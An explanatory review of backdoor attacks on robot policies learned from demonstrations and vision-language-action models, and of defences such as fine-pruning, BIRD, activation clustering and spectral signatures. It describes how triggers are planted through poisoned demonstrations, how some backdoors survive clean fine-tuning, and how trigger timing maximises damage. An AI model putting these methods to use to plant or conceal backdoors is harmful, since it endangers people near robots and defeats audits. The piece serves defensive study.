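# Activation analysis and certified training as defences against backdoors in imitation-learned robot policies

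## What is a backdoor in a robot trained from demonstrations, and how is a defence judged?

A backdoor in a robot's control software is hidden behaviour that an attacker adds during training and that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. The robot does its job when the trigger is absent, but when it appears the robot might drop the part it is carrying, accelerate into a bend, or carry out a different task. The term comes from computer security, where it means a secret way past a login. In a neural network, the backdoor is learned from training examples that tie the trigger to the unwanted action. It is stored in the same weights as the robot's legitimate skills, so a reviewer can't find it by looking for a suspicious line of code.

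*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists backdoors among the threats to robots that run on neural networks. Others include adversarial attacks, which make small changes to the input of a system trained without tampering, and sensor attacks such as spoofing and jamming. These other attacks happen while the robot is running. A backdoor attacker acts mostly before then, so defenders have to check the training data and the trained network as well as the camera feed.

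### Learning by copying

The usual way to train a robot from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. A person steers the robot through a task, often by remote control, and a computer records what the robot observed at each moment together with the action the person chose. This gives a dataset of pairs, an observation o and an action a. A neural network, the policy, then learns to predict a from o. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

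L(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(a | o) ]

Here p_θ(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action, and E is the average over the dataset. The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on whatever the demonstrator did, even if the action was not sensible or the recording is fake. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) say that an attacker can exploit this, since demonstrations often come from third parties or crowdsourced operators and nobody checks what the recorded motions mean.

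Once trained, the policy repeatedly takes an observation and outputs an action, which changes the scene and therefore the next observation. One wrong move may put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers, where its next move is likely to be worse. Researchers call these compounding errors. An image classifier does not have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph does not affect the next. An attacker who triggers one wrong move by a robot can therefore set off others.

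The largest policies of this kind are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, often with the robot's joint positions, and outputs an action. For a typical arm, the action is seven numbers, three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. Developers train a base model on large, varied datasets, and users then fine-tune it on demonstrations from their own workplace. Researchers most often attack OpenVLA, whose weights anyone can download, and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 models. They usually test these attacks on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks in four sets of ten.

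A policy computes many intermediate numbers between receiving an observation and producing an action. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and a layer's activation is the list of these numbers for all its neurons. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every camera frame. A trigger that changes the robot's action must also change some activations, but that change is hard to recognise without knowing the trigger.

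### A red patch in a racing game

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest small example. It uses Car Racing, a simulated driving game in which the policy receives a 96-by-96-pixel colour image and picks one of five actions: do nothing, gas, left, right or brake. The demonstrations came from a program that had learned the game by trial and error.

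The attack added a red patch of 3 by 3 pixels to the corner of some frames in which the demonstrator had pressed the gas, and left the recorded actions and all other data unchanged. Security researchers call this clean-label poisoning, because each recorded action is still the right one for its frame. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the driving and would have to notice nine altered pixels out of the 9,216 in a frame.

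Marking 5% of the gas frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to implant the backdoor. Over ten training runs, the poisoned policy earned a mean reward of 839 without the trigger, compared with 841 for a policy trained on clean data, a difference of about one standard error. When the patch was in the image, the poisoned policy output "gas" 96.45% of the time. The clean policy did so on 30.8% of patched images, since gas is a common action. With a patch of fixed random noise, which is harder for a person to notice, the poisoned policy's rate was 80.35%.

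Poisoning more of the data did not help the attacker, whose control was already near 100% at the 5% level in a separate sweep. Normal driving held up until the marked share of gas frames passed 70 to 80%, then collapsed. A likely reason is that a policy trained with the patch on every gas frame is unlikely to accelerate without it.

Kalra and colleagues then tested how much damage the trigger does and found that it depended heavily on timing. They allowed the attacker to show the patch 100 times. Showing it at random moments lowered the mean reward from 833 to 795. A better-informed attacker watched the policy's output probabilities and showed the patch when the policy was almost certain of some action other than gas, such as a left turn in a sharp bend. This lowered the mean reward to −4,732, with a standard error of 1,179. With the noise patch, the same strategy did much less damage, lowering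 the reward from 858 to 577.

So a test on the normal task could not have found this backdoor. Such a test samples the inputs on which the attacker wanted the policy to behave well. More trials would give a more precise estimate of clean performance but no information about the trigger. Even a tester who knew about the patch but showed it at random moments would have seen the reward drop by less than 5%, and might have attributed the drop to noise.

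Car Racing is a toy problem with a small network and an attacker who edits the image digitally, but Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern on real industrial arms. They altered five demonstration episodes, 10% of the set, and trained policies for a FANUC arm and an xArm to sort screws or pack parts. The triggers were ordinary workshop objects at the edge of the camera's view. The poisoned policies completed the task in 8 to 10 of 10 runs without the trigger, and with it 8 to 10 of 10 runs ended as the attacker intended, for example with the arm dropping a screw in mid-lift. Ten runs per condition is few, and the paper reports no unpoisoned policy for comparison, but the effect is too large to be chance. A conventional safety monitor would not detect the dropped screw, because dropping it breaks no limit on joint position, speed or force.

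### Who the attacker is, and what that leaves to inspect

In both of those studies, the attacker could change only the demonstrations. This attacker, the data poisoner, might be a contributor to a public dataset or a contractor who records demonstrations. The user still trains the policy, so the defender can inspect the data, including the poisoned demonstrations, as well as the training run, the finished weights, and the activations while the robot works. The defender can also modify or repeat the training run.

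An attacker who poisons the training data does not need a visible trigger. In *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a slight change in the arm's starting posture, and policies learned to respond to it from a dataset in which 10% of the demonstrations were poisoned. Five policies, including π0 and OpenVLA, were tested on a real SO-101 arm. They failed in between 89.5% and 98.3% of runs with the trigger, while their success rates without it stayed within four percentage points of those of unpoisoned policies.

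The other attacker supplies the finished model. Training a large VLA is expensive, so users pay an outside firm to do it or download a base model that someone else has trained. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes the attacker is an outside firm that can change both the training procedure and the data. Its trigger is a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick. On OpenVLA in LIBERO, its mean attack success was 96 to 98%, depending on the trigger, and clean success was never more than five percentage points below the unattacked model's.

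Users commonly fine-tune a downloaded model on their own clean data, which weakens many backdoors. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces INFUSE, a backdoor designed to survive this fine-tuning. The attacker poisons the base model before distribution, without seeing the user's data, and uses a blue mug as the trigger. After clean fine-tuning, INFUSE's attack success rate averaged 95.3% on OpenVLA and 85.9% on π0.5 in LIBERO, and 79.8% on a real arm. The corresponding rates for BadVLA were 31.7%, 45.2% and 36.6%.

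A defender has much less to work with when the attacker supplies the model. The original demonstrations and training records are usually missing, and any that are provided come from the attacker. The defender still has the weights, and also the activations if the hardware running the model exposes them. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this position in *TrustVLA*, a defence that monitors a policy as it runs. In their setting, the user can read the network's internal states and record a few clean runs, but has no triggered example and does not know what the trigger looks like or where it will appear.

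The available defences depend on whether the attacker poisoned the training data or supplied the trained model. A proof that limits how far bad data can have moved a policy requires the data and the training procedure, so it can help against a data poisoner but not against a supplier who trained the model privately. Activation analysis needs only the model and some inputs, so it applies in both cases, though there is less evidence to work from when the supplier did the training.

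Some attacks fall between the two, and their headline figures are easy to misread. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations. The robot then completed an entire task of the attacker's choosing in 78.2% of triggered runs, averaged over four VLAs. The best earlier attack reached 15.5% at the same poisoning rate. But Huang and Chen's attacker also controls the fine-tuning, so we can't infer much from the 78.2% figure about what someone could achieve by slipping 1% of bad demonstrations into another person's dataset. The earlier attacks, which mixed clean and poisoned data in ordinary training, are probably a closer guide.

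An attacker may also add a backdoor after training. *FlipVLA* (2026) does this by altering individual bits in a model's stored weights. On the robot model GR00T N1.7, success with the trigger object in view fell from 380 runs in 400 to 30 in 400, while success without it changed by less than one percentage point. Auditing the training data or the training run would not reveal this attack, since both can be clean.

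A trigger can be a word in the instruction as well as a patch, an object or a posture. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs many attacks under one protocol, includes one backdoor triggered by adding "carefully" to the instruction and another triggered by the word "magic" combined with an object on the table. In the second case, the word alone worked better (66.7%) than the object alone (46.2%) or the two together (58.4%). A defence that inspects only camera images cannot detect a phrase or a joint angle, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the image filter they built for their own robot arms.

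### Measuring attacks and defences

Any evaluation first needs the clean success rate, which is the share of trigger-free runs in which the robot completes its task. Papers define this rate in roughly the same way, but they use "attack success rate" for quantities that can differ by tens of percentage points on the same policy.

For VLAs a useful version is the one that Fu and colleagues call VLA-ASR. Let S₀ be the success rate without the trigger and S₁ the success rate with it. Then

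VLA-ASR = max( 0, (S₀ − S₁) / (S₀ + ε) ) × 100%

where ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁶) that prevents division by zero. This is the share of the robot's normal success that disappears when the trigger appears. With their defence running, one poisoned policy succeeded in 98.2% of runs without the trigger and 97.6% with it. The loss is 0.6 points out of 98.2, so VLA-ASR is 0.6%. Each rate comes from 500 runs, which makes the difference three runs. Undefended, the same policy went from 97.8% to zero, a VLA-ASR of 100%.

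Work on image classifiers normally measures instead how often triggered inputs produce the attacker's target output. The 96.45% for the red patch in Car Racing is such a rate. It covers single decisions, whereas VLA-ASR covers whole tasks, and the two can differ. The Car Racing policy pressed the gas nearly every time it met the patch, but it lost less than 5% of its reward when the patch appeared at random moments. BadVLA has no target action, so it has no target rate to report, although its trigger makes the robot move incoherently and fail completely.

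| Work | What counts as attack success | What it is compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kalra and colleagues | The policy outputs "gas" on a frame with the patch | The clean policy's rate, 30.8%, reported separately |
| Guo and colleagues | A triggered run fails, for any reason | Nothing |
| Fu and colleagues | Relative loss of task success | The same policy without the trigger |
| *BadVLA*; Zhou and colleagues | Relative loss of task success, scaled down if clean success has also dropped | An unpoisoned policy, with and without the trigger |
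| Li and colleagues | Three separate rates: task failure, a motionless arm, the attacker's exact action sequence | Clean performance, reported separately |
| Huang and colleagues | The robot completes the attacker's task | An unpoisoned policy, which scores 0% |

The measure in the second row can mislead because it isn't compared with performance without the trigger. On the long tasks in LIBERO, Guo and colleagues report 45.7% attack success against ACT, a comparatively small policy. But that policy completes only 48.3% of these tasks without the trigger, a failure rate of 51.7%. It therefore did slightly better with the trigger, and VLA-ASR would be zero. Their real-arm results do not have this problem, since clean success there was mostly above 80%. Li and colleagues warn more generally that a run may fail because of the attack or because of the model's own errors.

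Relative measures can make an attack seem larger than it is when the policy often fails even without the trigger. INFUSE's 79.8% on a real arm comes from a policy that completed 28.3% of its tasks without the trigger (the unpoisoned model completed 29.3%) and about 5% with the trigger mug in view. The trigger therefore spoiled about 23 runs in every hundred, which is a serious effect but smaller than the 79.8% alone suggests.

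An attack's success rate also depends on whether the attacker wants the robot to fail or to perform specific actions. In the AttackVLA benchmark, BadVLA made nearly every triggered run fail. The benchmark's own backdoor, which succeeds only if the robot reproduces a chosen action sequence, had an average success rate of 58.4%. Making a robot fail is easier than steering it, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the attacks.

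A defence should lower the attack success rate, but a low rate alone is weak evidence that the defence works. By the formula above, a robot that never completes a task also has a VLA-ASR of zero. One defence that Li and colleagues tried, a protective sentence placed before each instruction, cut both the attacker's success and the robot's ordinary success to 0%. Judging a defence therefore requires three rates: clean success before the defence, clean success after it, and success with the trigger present.

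Detectors, which raise an alarm and may leave the response to someone else, have two further measures. The detection rate is the share of triggered cases that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of trigger-free cases that it flags, and it depends heavily on whether a case is a single frame or a whole run. Robot tasks can last hundreds of steps. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of frames independently, it would raise a false alarm in about 87% of clean 200-frame runs. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but per-frame and per-run rates are still not comparable.

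A defence is also judged by the attacks it has been tested against. Most evaluations use attacks designed before the defence existed. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. It is a more demanding test, and a realistic one, because a real attacker can read the paper too. For example, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter looks for triggers away from the objects the robot is handling, and that an attacker who knew this could put the trigger on one of those objects.

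A certificate avoids this race, at least in principle, because it is a proved bound that holds for every attack within a stated poisoning budget, a limit on how many training items the attacker can change and by how much. The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger or how clever the attacker is. Judging a certificate means checking how large the budget is and whether the bound covers one action, the policy's weights, or the outcome of a whole task. The attacks above give a rough idea of the budgets that matter, from 2.31% of frames in Car Racing to five altered episodes on an industrial arm.

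Activation analysis and certified training defend a robot that learns from demonstrations in different ways. Activation analysis looks for the backdoor itself by comparing the network's internal activity on different inputs and searching for neurons, demonstrations or moments of operation that stand out. Its usefulness depends on how reliably real backdoors leave such signs and how well an attacker can avoid leaving them. Certified training analyses or changes the training procedure to bound what any tampering within the budget could have done to the policy, without searching for a backdoor. Its usefulness depends on whether the budget is large enough, and the bound tight enough, to give a useful guarantee about a robot.

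## Do neurons that stay silent on ordinary inputs reveal a backdoor?

The simplest form of activation analysis looks for dormant neurons, whose activations stay near zero on ordinary inputs. A backdoored policy has to react to a trigger that it almost never meets in normal work, so it may have neurons that are dormant on ordinary camera frames and activate strongly when the trigger appears. If a backdoor depends on dormant neurons, a defender can look for them without knowing the trigger and delete them without harming the robot's ordinary skills.

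There is some reason to expect a backdoor to use neurons that stay silent on ordinary inputs. Training on clean demonstrations adjusts the neurons that clean frames activate, so a link between the trigger and the attacker's action can form more easily in neurons that those frames leave inactive. But training does not guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the policy's output actions. A network that spreads the backdoor across its most active neurons gets the same loss as one that uses separate neurons for it, as long as the outputs match. Only experiments can show which happens in practice.

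### Pruning, then fine-tuning

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) turned the idea into a defence for neural-network classifiers, and researchers still adapt it when they want a standard defence to try on a robot. The defender needs the trained network and some clean inputs, but not the original training data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on N clean inputs and record each neuron's mean activation, mᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ |aᵢ(xₙ)|, where aᵢ(xₙ) is the activation of neuron i on input xₙ.
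2. Rank the neurons from the lowest mean to the highest.
3. Prune the quietest neuron, which means fixing its output at zero. Test the network on clean inputs, then prune the next quietest, and stop when clean performance starts to drop.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean data, to recover lost performance and overwrite any of the backdoor that is left.

Fine-tuning alone would miss a backdoor in a dormant neuron. Suppose that neuron i feeds a neuron in the next layer through a weight w, and call the total input to that next neuron z. Training changes w in proportion to the gradient of the loss L:

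∂L/∂w = aᵢ × ∂L/∂z

If neuron i's activation aᵢ is zero on every clean input, the gradient for its outgoing weight w is also zero, so further training on clean data leaves w at the value the attacker's training gave it. Pruning the neuron first removes the connection.

*Fine-Pruning* tested the defence on three backdoor attacks. Against targeted attacks, in which the trigger should produce one chosen label, the defence completely removed the backdoor's effect in most cases. It was less effective against an untargeted attack on traffic-sign recognition, in which any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, and reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 29%. Many attacks on robots also only need to make the robot fail, so the traffic-sign result is probably the better guide to how well the defence would work on robot policies.

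The paper also tested an attacker who expects pruning and trains the backdoor to avoid dormant neurons. On traffic signs, fine-pruning cut this attacker's success from 90% to 37%. Fine-tuning alone worked about as well, which fits the equation above: when the backdoor uses neurons that are active on clean data, aᵢ is no longer zero and fine-tuning can change their weights. But fine-tuning alone doesn't remove the ordinary attack, because clean data can't change the weights on its dormant neurons, so a defender has reason to prune as well.

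### An example with six neurons

The invented numbers below describe one layer of a policy that picks up machine parts and has a backdoor that makes the gripper open early. In one version of the policy, neuron E is used only by the backdoor. In the other, the backdoor uses neuron C, which the robot also needs for gripping.

| Neuron | Normal job | Mean activation on clean frames | With trigger, backdoor in E | With trigger, backdoor in C |
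| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Locates the part | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | Follows the arm | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | Controls the grip | 0.500 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| D | Stops the arm if a hand comes near | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E | None | 0.010 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| F | None | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The defender sees only the column of clean means and prunes F, D and E in that order. Suppose the robot's clean success rate stays at 95% through all three deletions, then falls to 40% when the defender also prunes C. The defender restores C and stops. If the backdoor was in E, pruning has removed it.

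The emergency stop is gone too. Neuron D reaches 0.80 when a hand enters the workspace, but a hand is visible in only one clean frame in a hundred, which gives the mean of 0.008. The loss did not affect the success rate because nobody reached into the workspace during the test runs. Fine-tuning will not restore the stop unless its data include hands. A defender could protect D by ranking neurons by their highest clean activation instead of their mean, since D peaks at 0.80 and E stays around 0.01. This works only if the clean data include a hand, because otherwise D and E look the same.

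The backdoor could instead be in C, with the gripper opening whenever C exceeds 1. On clean frames C stays between 0.2 and 0.8, so the gripper holds. The trigger raises C to 1.6, and the gripper opens. C's clean mean is still 0.500, so the ranking is unchanged, the defender deletes the same three neurons, and the backdoor survives. Pruning could remove it only by deleting C, which would also destroy the robot's grip. The defender cannot use clean activations to distinguish the two versions of this policy.

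### How many neurons are quiet anyway

A search for quiet neurons can miss a backdoor that lies elsewhere in the network, and it can flag neurons that have no part in a backdoor. The second problem matters more if an untampered network also has many quiet neurons.

One count exists for a robot model. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, ran ordinary inputs through OpenVLA-7B and called a neuron dormant if its average activation was below 0.001. About 1.8% of the model's tunable backbone met that definition, with the share rising from 0.5% in the shallow layers to 3.2% in the deep ones. (The text gives the 1.8% as a share of parameters, while the accompanying table gives it as a share of neurons.)

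OpenVLA's language backbone has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward block, about 352,000 in all. If 1.8% of those are dormant, a defender would find roughly 6,300 dormant neurons in a model that nobody has attacked. A backdoor that used 30 neurons of its own would make up less than half a percent of the list. A defender can still use the list to guide pruning, which doesn't require knowing which neurons belong to the backdoor, but a buyer can't use it to determine whether the model has a backdoor at all.

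The count of dormant neurons also depends on the activation threshold, which doesn't account for a neuron's effect on the next layer. That effect is the neuron's activation multiplied by its outgoing weight, so a weak activation with a large weight can matter more than a strong one with a small weight. Dormancy also depends on the sampled inputs. A neuron that responds to transparent objects will look dormant if the defender's clean recordings contain only opaque ones.

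Deleting single neurons also makes more sense if each neuron serves only one function. Researchers have often found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and deleting one of these removes useful behaviour along with any backdoor behaviour it supports.

Even if every neuron had one main function on ordinary inputs, a backdoor could still go undetected. A neuron could serve that function with positive activations and respond to a trigger with negative ones. Fine-pruning ranks neurons by their average activation magnitude, so it would rank this neuron as active. A neuron could also serve two purposes at different times, as neuron C does if the trigger is rare.

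### What happened when researchers pruned robot policies

Two groups have tried fine-pruning on backdoored robot policies. Both report that it failed, but neither test tells us much about dormant neurons.

Guo and colleagues tried pruning against State Backdoor, an attack triggered by a slight change in the arm's starting posture. They pruned up to 10% of the network. The attack success rate stayed above 90% at every pruning level, while the robot's normal performance got worse as they pruned more. They concluded that pruning further would be impractical.

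However, they describe fine-pruning as removing "neurons with large weights", which is odd because the method is supposed to remove quiet ones. A dormant neuron may have large weights that matter only when the trigger is present, or it may have tiny ones. Many neurons with large weights contribute a lot to normal behaviour, so deleting them first would probably damage it early, as it did here. If the description is accurate, the experiment did not test whether the backdoor was in quiet neurons. If it is only a loose summary and the code ranked neurons by activation, the result counts against that hypothesis. They also don't mention fine-tuning the network after pruning, although fine-tuning is half of the original defence.

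The attack success rate counts any failed run with the trigger as a successful attack. As pruning damages the policy, more runs fail for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, so the rate stays high whether or not the backdoor still works. The results at light pruning are more informative, because the robot could still do its job when the trigger was absent.

Fu and colleagues, whose own defence monitors the policy while it runs, reproduced fine-pruning as a comparison. They applied it mainly to OpenVLA models carrying INFUSE, the backdoor that an attacker plants in a base model before distribution. Without any defence, these models completed between 92.6% and 97.6% of clean runs on three of the four LIBERO task sets and 98% on the fourth, Object. After fine-pruning, they did much worse:

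| Poisoned model and LIBERO task set | Successes without trigger | Successes with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INFUSE, Spatial | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| INFUSE, Object | 77 of 179 | 0 of 149 |
| INFUSE, Goal | 1 of 83 | 0 of 92 |
| INFUSE, LIBERO-10 | 0 of 66 | 0 of 70 |
| BadVLA, Spatial | 1 of 144 | 0 of 151 |

Only the Spatial test of INFUSE ran for the planned 500 episodes in both conditions; the other tests stopped early. Fu and colleagues label the BadVLA row a proxy for fine-pruning. They left all of these figures out of their main comparison, which is reasonable because you can't tell whether a trigger still works when the robot can't do anything.

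The Object row is the exception. The pruned policy completed 43% of its runs without the trigger but failed all 149 runs with it. If the trigger had stopped working, 149 failures out of 149 would be almost impossible, unless the two unfinished tests happened to cover very different tasks. Here, then, fine-pruning destroyed more than half of the robot's competence and left the backdoor working.

It is less clear why the policies collapsed. The original procedure prunes gradually and stops when clean performance drops, so a defender who followed it would not end up with a robot that fails 500 times out of 500. Fu and colleagues don't report how much of the network they pruned. They may have pruned too much at once, or the fine-tuning may have failed to repair the damage. Errors also compound in robot control, unlike in classification, so a small loss of accuracy at each step can ruin a whole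 run.

Neither group ran a convincing test, which would rank neurons by their activation on clean inputs, prune in small steps, fine-tune after each one, and report success with and without the trigger throughout. It would also put an unpoisoned policy through the same steps to show how much damage pruning itself causes.

### Looking for the loudest neurons instead

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) took almost the opposite approach and had much more success, though not with policies that learned from demonstrations. It defends policies trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to collect reward. It singles out the individual neurons that are most active when a suspected trigger is present, rather than those that stay quiet without it.

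The defender first needs a suspected trigger. An attacker who plants a backdoor through reinforcement learning gives the policy a high false reward for taking the bad action when the trigger appears. Many such policies come with a value function, a second network that predicts future reward, and this network learns the false reward too. BIRD therefore searches for a small, compact change to the input that makes the policy choose actions with the highest predicted value. In a backdoored policy, the search should find something close to the real trigger.

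The defender then tests the policy in a clean environment with and without this reconstructed trigger. If the trigger lowers the real reward by at least 90% of the largest possible difference, BIRD classifies the policy as backdoored. To remove the backdoor, BIRD feeds in the reconstructed trigger, records every neuron's activation, and resets the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero. It then retrains the whole network with the trigger present and the correct reward, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its old behaviour on clean inputs.

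The reconstructed trigger often differs from the real one in shape and size, but Chen and colleagues found that both strongly activate many of the same neurons. Resetting those neurons can therefore disable the real trigger even when the reconstruction is poor.

The tests covered Atari games, simulated two-player contests and a cooperative combat game, with five backdoored policies in each setting. The table shows results for four of the nine settings. The numbers are game scores for Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest, and win rates for the combat game.

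| Setting | No trigger, before defence | Trigger, before defence | Trigger, after fine-tuning alone | Trigger, after BIRD | No trigger, after BIRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 11 | 269 | 320 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 | 13,389 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 159 | 1,686 | 1,741 |
| Cooperative combat (COMA) | 93.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 90.7% | 89.2% |

Fine-tuning in a clean environment did almost nothing, as expected if the backdoor used neurons that stay silent on clean inputs. With BIRD, performance came close to normal. Among the Atari games in the paper's main results, SpaceInvaders had the largest drop in average score without the trigger, from 610 to 529.

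Retraining the network with the reconstructed trigger worked better when Chen and colleagues also reset the neurons. In the combat game, the win rate with the real trigger was 90.7% with the reset and 6.7% without it. The difference was smaller in a simulated contest called You-Shall-Not-Pass, at 46.7% with the reset and 29.5% without it. So at least in these networks, a few dozen neurons carried enough of the backdoor that resetting them made removal possible.

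BIRD was also tested against an attacker who knows about the reset and trains the policy to avoid unusually high activations. It still raised the average SpaceInvaders score with the trigger from 170 to 512, close to the clean score of 563. This is only one adaptive attack in one game, but fine-pruning's robot tests included no adaptive attacks.

Detection was less consistent across settings than removal. Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored and five clean policies in each setting and scored detection with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed backdoors and false alarms. The score was 1.0 in the combat game and 0.91 in Qbert, but only 0.67 in You-Shall-Not-Pass.

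BIRD relies on a false reward and a value function that has absorbed it. A policy trained by behaviour cloning usually has neither, because it learned from demonstrated actions. Chen and colleagues discuss a version for cases where the value function is missing, but retraining still needs an environment that gives the correct reward, which is hard to supply for a real arm sorting screws, though easy in Breakout. The networks here are also far smaller than a VLA with billions of parameters, where the 30 most active neurons might hold very little of a backdoor.

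The idea of comparing activations with and without a likely trigger does carry over. In the six-neuron example, this comparison would identify whichever of C and E contains the backdoor, which clean activations alone could not do. The hard part is then finding a good enough trigger to test with.

### When fine-tuning is the only defence

Most users of a downloaded robot model will never prune it, but they will fine-tune it on their own demonstrations. This mostly removes some backdoors but leaves others dangerous. Zhou and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor in OpenVLA by training it on one large set of simulated tasks, then fine-tuned it on clean demonstrations of other tasks. After fine-tuning, a conventional backdoor that pairs a visual patch with a wrong action had an average attack success rate of 7.8%. BadVLA's rate was 31.7%, much lower than usual but still dangerous. On the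 Spatial tasks, for example, the robot succeeded in 92.4% of runs without the trigger and 54% with it.

INFUSE, their own attack, stayed at 95.3% under the same treatment. The gap was similar on another VLA, SpatialVLA, in the SimplerEnv simulator, where INFUSE averaged 91.7% and BadVLA 39.4%. As on the real arm, some of these tasks have low success rates to begin with. One policy put a spoon on a towel in 14.6% of runs without the trigger and 1% with it, so the trigger caused only about 14 more failures per hundred runs.

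INFUSE survives fine-tuning because it is stored in the parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. Zhou and colleagues found that the vision system and the language backbone change 100 to 1,000 times less during fine-tuning than the part that outputs actions and the part that reads the joint positions. The backdoor had a 95.3% success rate when stored in the parts that barely change, 42.2% when spread through the whole model, and 10.8% when confined to the parts that change most.

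Zhou and colleagues measured how much weights and activations changed during fine-tuning, not how active the backdoor's neurons are on clean inputs, so their result doesn't support the dormant-neuron hypothesis. The vision system, for example, is busy on every frame yet changes very little during fine-tuning. INFUSE could be using dormant neurons, busy ones or both. If it uses busy ones, the pruning step of fine-pruning passes over them and the fine-tuning step hardly alters their weights.

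Fu and colleagues reproduced the backdoor and confirmed that it persists through fine-tuning. On the Spatial tasks, the poisoned model succeeded in 483 of 500 clean runs before fine-tuning and 488 after. With the trigger present, it never succeeded, before or after. On the Object tasks, it succeeded in 495 clean runs before fine-tuning and 490 after, and again in no triggered runs. A user who fine-tuned this model and tested it only on ordinary tasks would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

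The evidence on BadVLA is less consistent. *BadVLA* reports a test in which a model backdoored on one LIBERO task set was fine-tuned further on another. Attack success on the new tasks was between 71% and 100%, far above the 31.7% that Zhou and colleagues found. The two experiments planted the backdoor on different tasks, which may account for part of the difference. BadVLA also puts its backdoor in the vision component, then freezes that component while training the rest of the model. If the component stayed frozen during the later fine-tuning, clean data could not have altered the backdoor, which may also help explain the difference. Whether a user's fine-tuning removes the backdoor may therefore depend on which parts of the model the user trains.

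A defender who has a clean copy of the original base model can use ΔW auditing, which finds the parts of the suspect model whose weights differ most from the clean copy and resets them. It does much less harm than fine-pruning did. When Fu and colleagues reset 20% of the parts, clean success stayed at or above 89% on every task set. But the trigger still removed an average of 60.1% of normal task success under INFUSE (from 20.9% on Spatial tasks to 98.9% on Goal tasks) and 99.9% under BadVLA. Zhou and colleagues, using their own models and a slightly different measure, found that the same 20% reset lowered INFUSE's attack success only from 95.3% to 90.4%. A user who got the base model from the attacker would have no clean copy to compare it with.

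## Can activations pick out the poisoned demonstrations before a policy is deployed?

A defender who trains the policy can also use activations to inspect the training data. The defender trains a first policy on the untrusted demonstrations, records the activations that each training example produces, removes the examples whose activations stand out, and trains again on the rest. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or, in principle, have any trusted data. This method can't help a user who has only the finished model.

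The two standard methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, date from 2018. They were designed for classifiers, which sort each input into one of a few classes, and they examine one class at a time.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the idea that a network can give a poisoned example and a clean one the same label for different reasons. In one of their datasets, some images labelled "speed limit" really show stop signs with a sticker on them. The network recognises these by the stop sign and the sticker, and recognises real speed-limit signs by their usual features, so the activations should differ. The procedure has six steps:

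1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by class and treat each class separately.
4. Compress each example's activations to about ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when there are thousands of dimensions.
5. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the examples lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
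6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

K-means always returns two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender must test whether either one is poisoned. One test is whether a cluster is small enough to be the attacker's share of the data. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The most reliable test in the paper was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the removed examples. If it puts most of them in another class, they were probably mislabelled poison.

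In the original experiments, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images of handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of each class was poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, so the separation came from what the network had learned. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and film reviews. Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether natural variety within a class would confuse the method, and accuracy stayed at 99.9% or above.

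### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) scores each example instead of assigning it to a cluster. R(xᵢ) denotes the activations that example xᵢ produces in a late layer of the network.

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and compute R(xᵢ) for every example.
2. Within each class, compute the mean activation R̄ and subtract it from each R(xᵢ).
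3. Find the direction v, a vector of length one, along which the centred activations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction: τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned.
6. Retrain from scratch on the rest.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They poisoned one class by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark as the trigger. In most runs the filter removed all or nearly all of these images. In the worst run among the main results it missed 57 of 250, but the trigger worked on only 2.0% of test images after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

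Step 5 removes a fixed quota from every class, including clean classes. The defender can therefore use the method to clean a dataset, but not to determine whether anyone had tampered with it.

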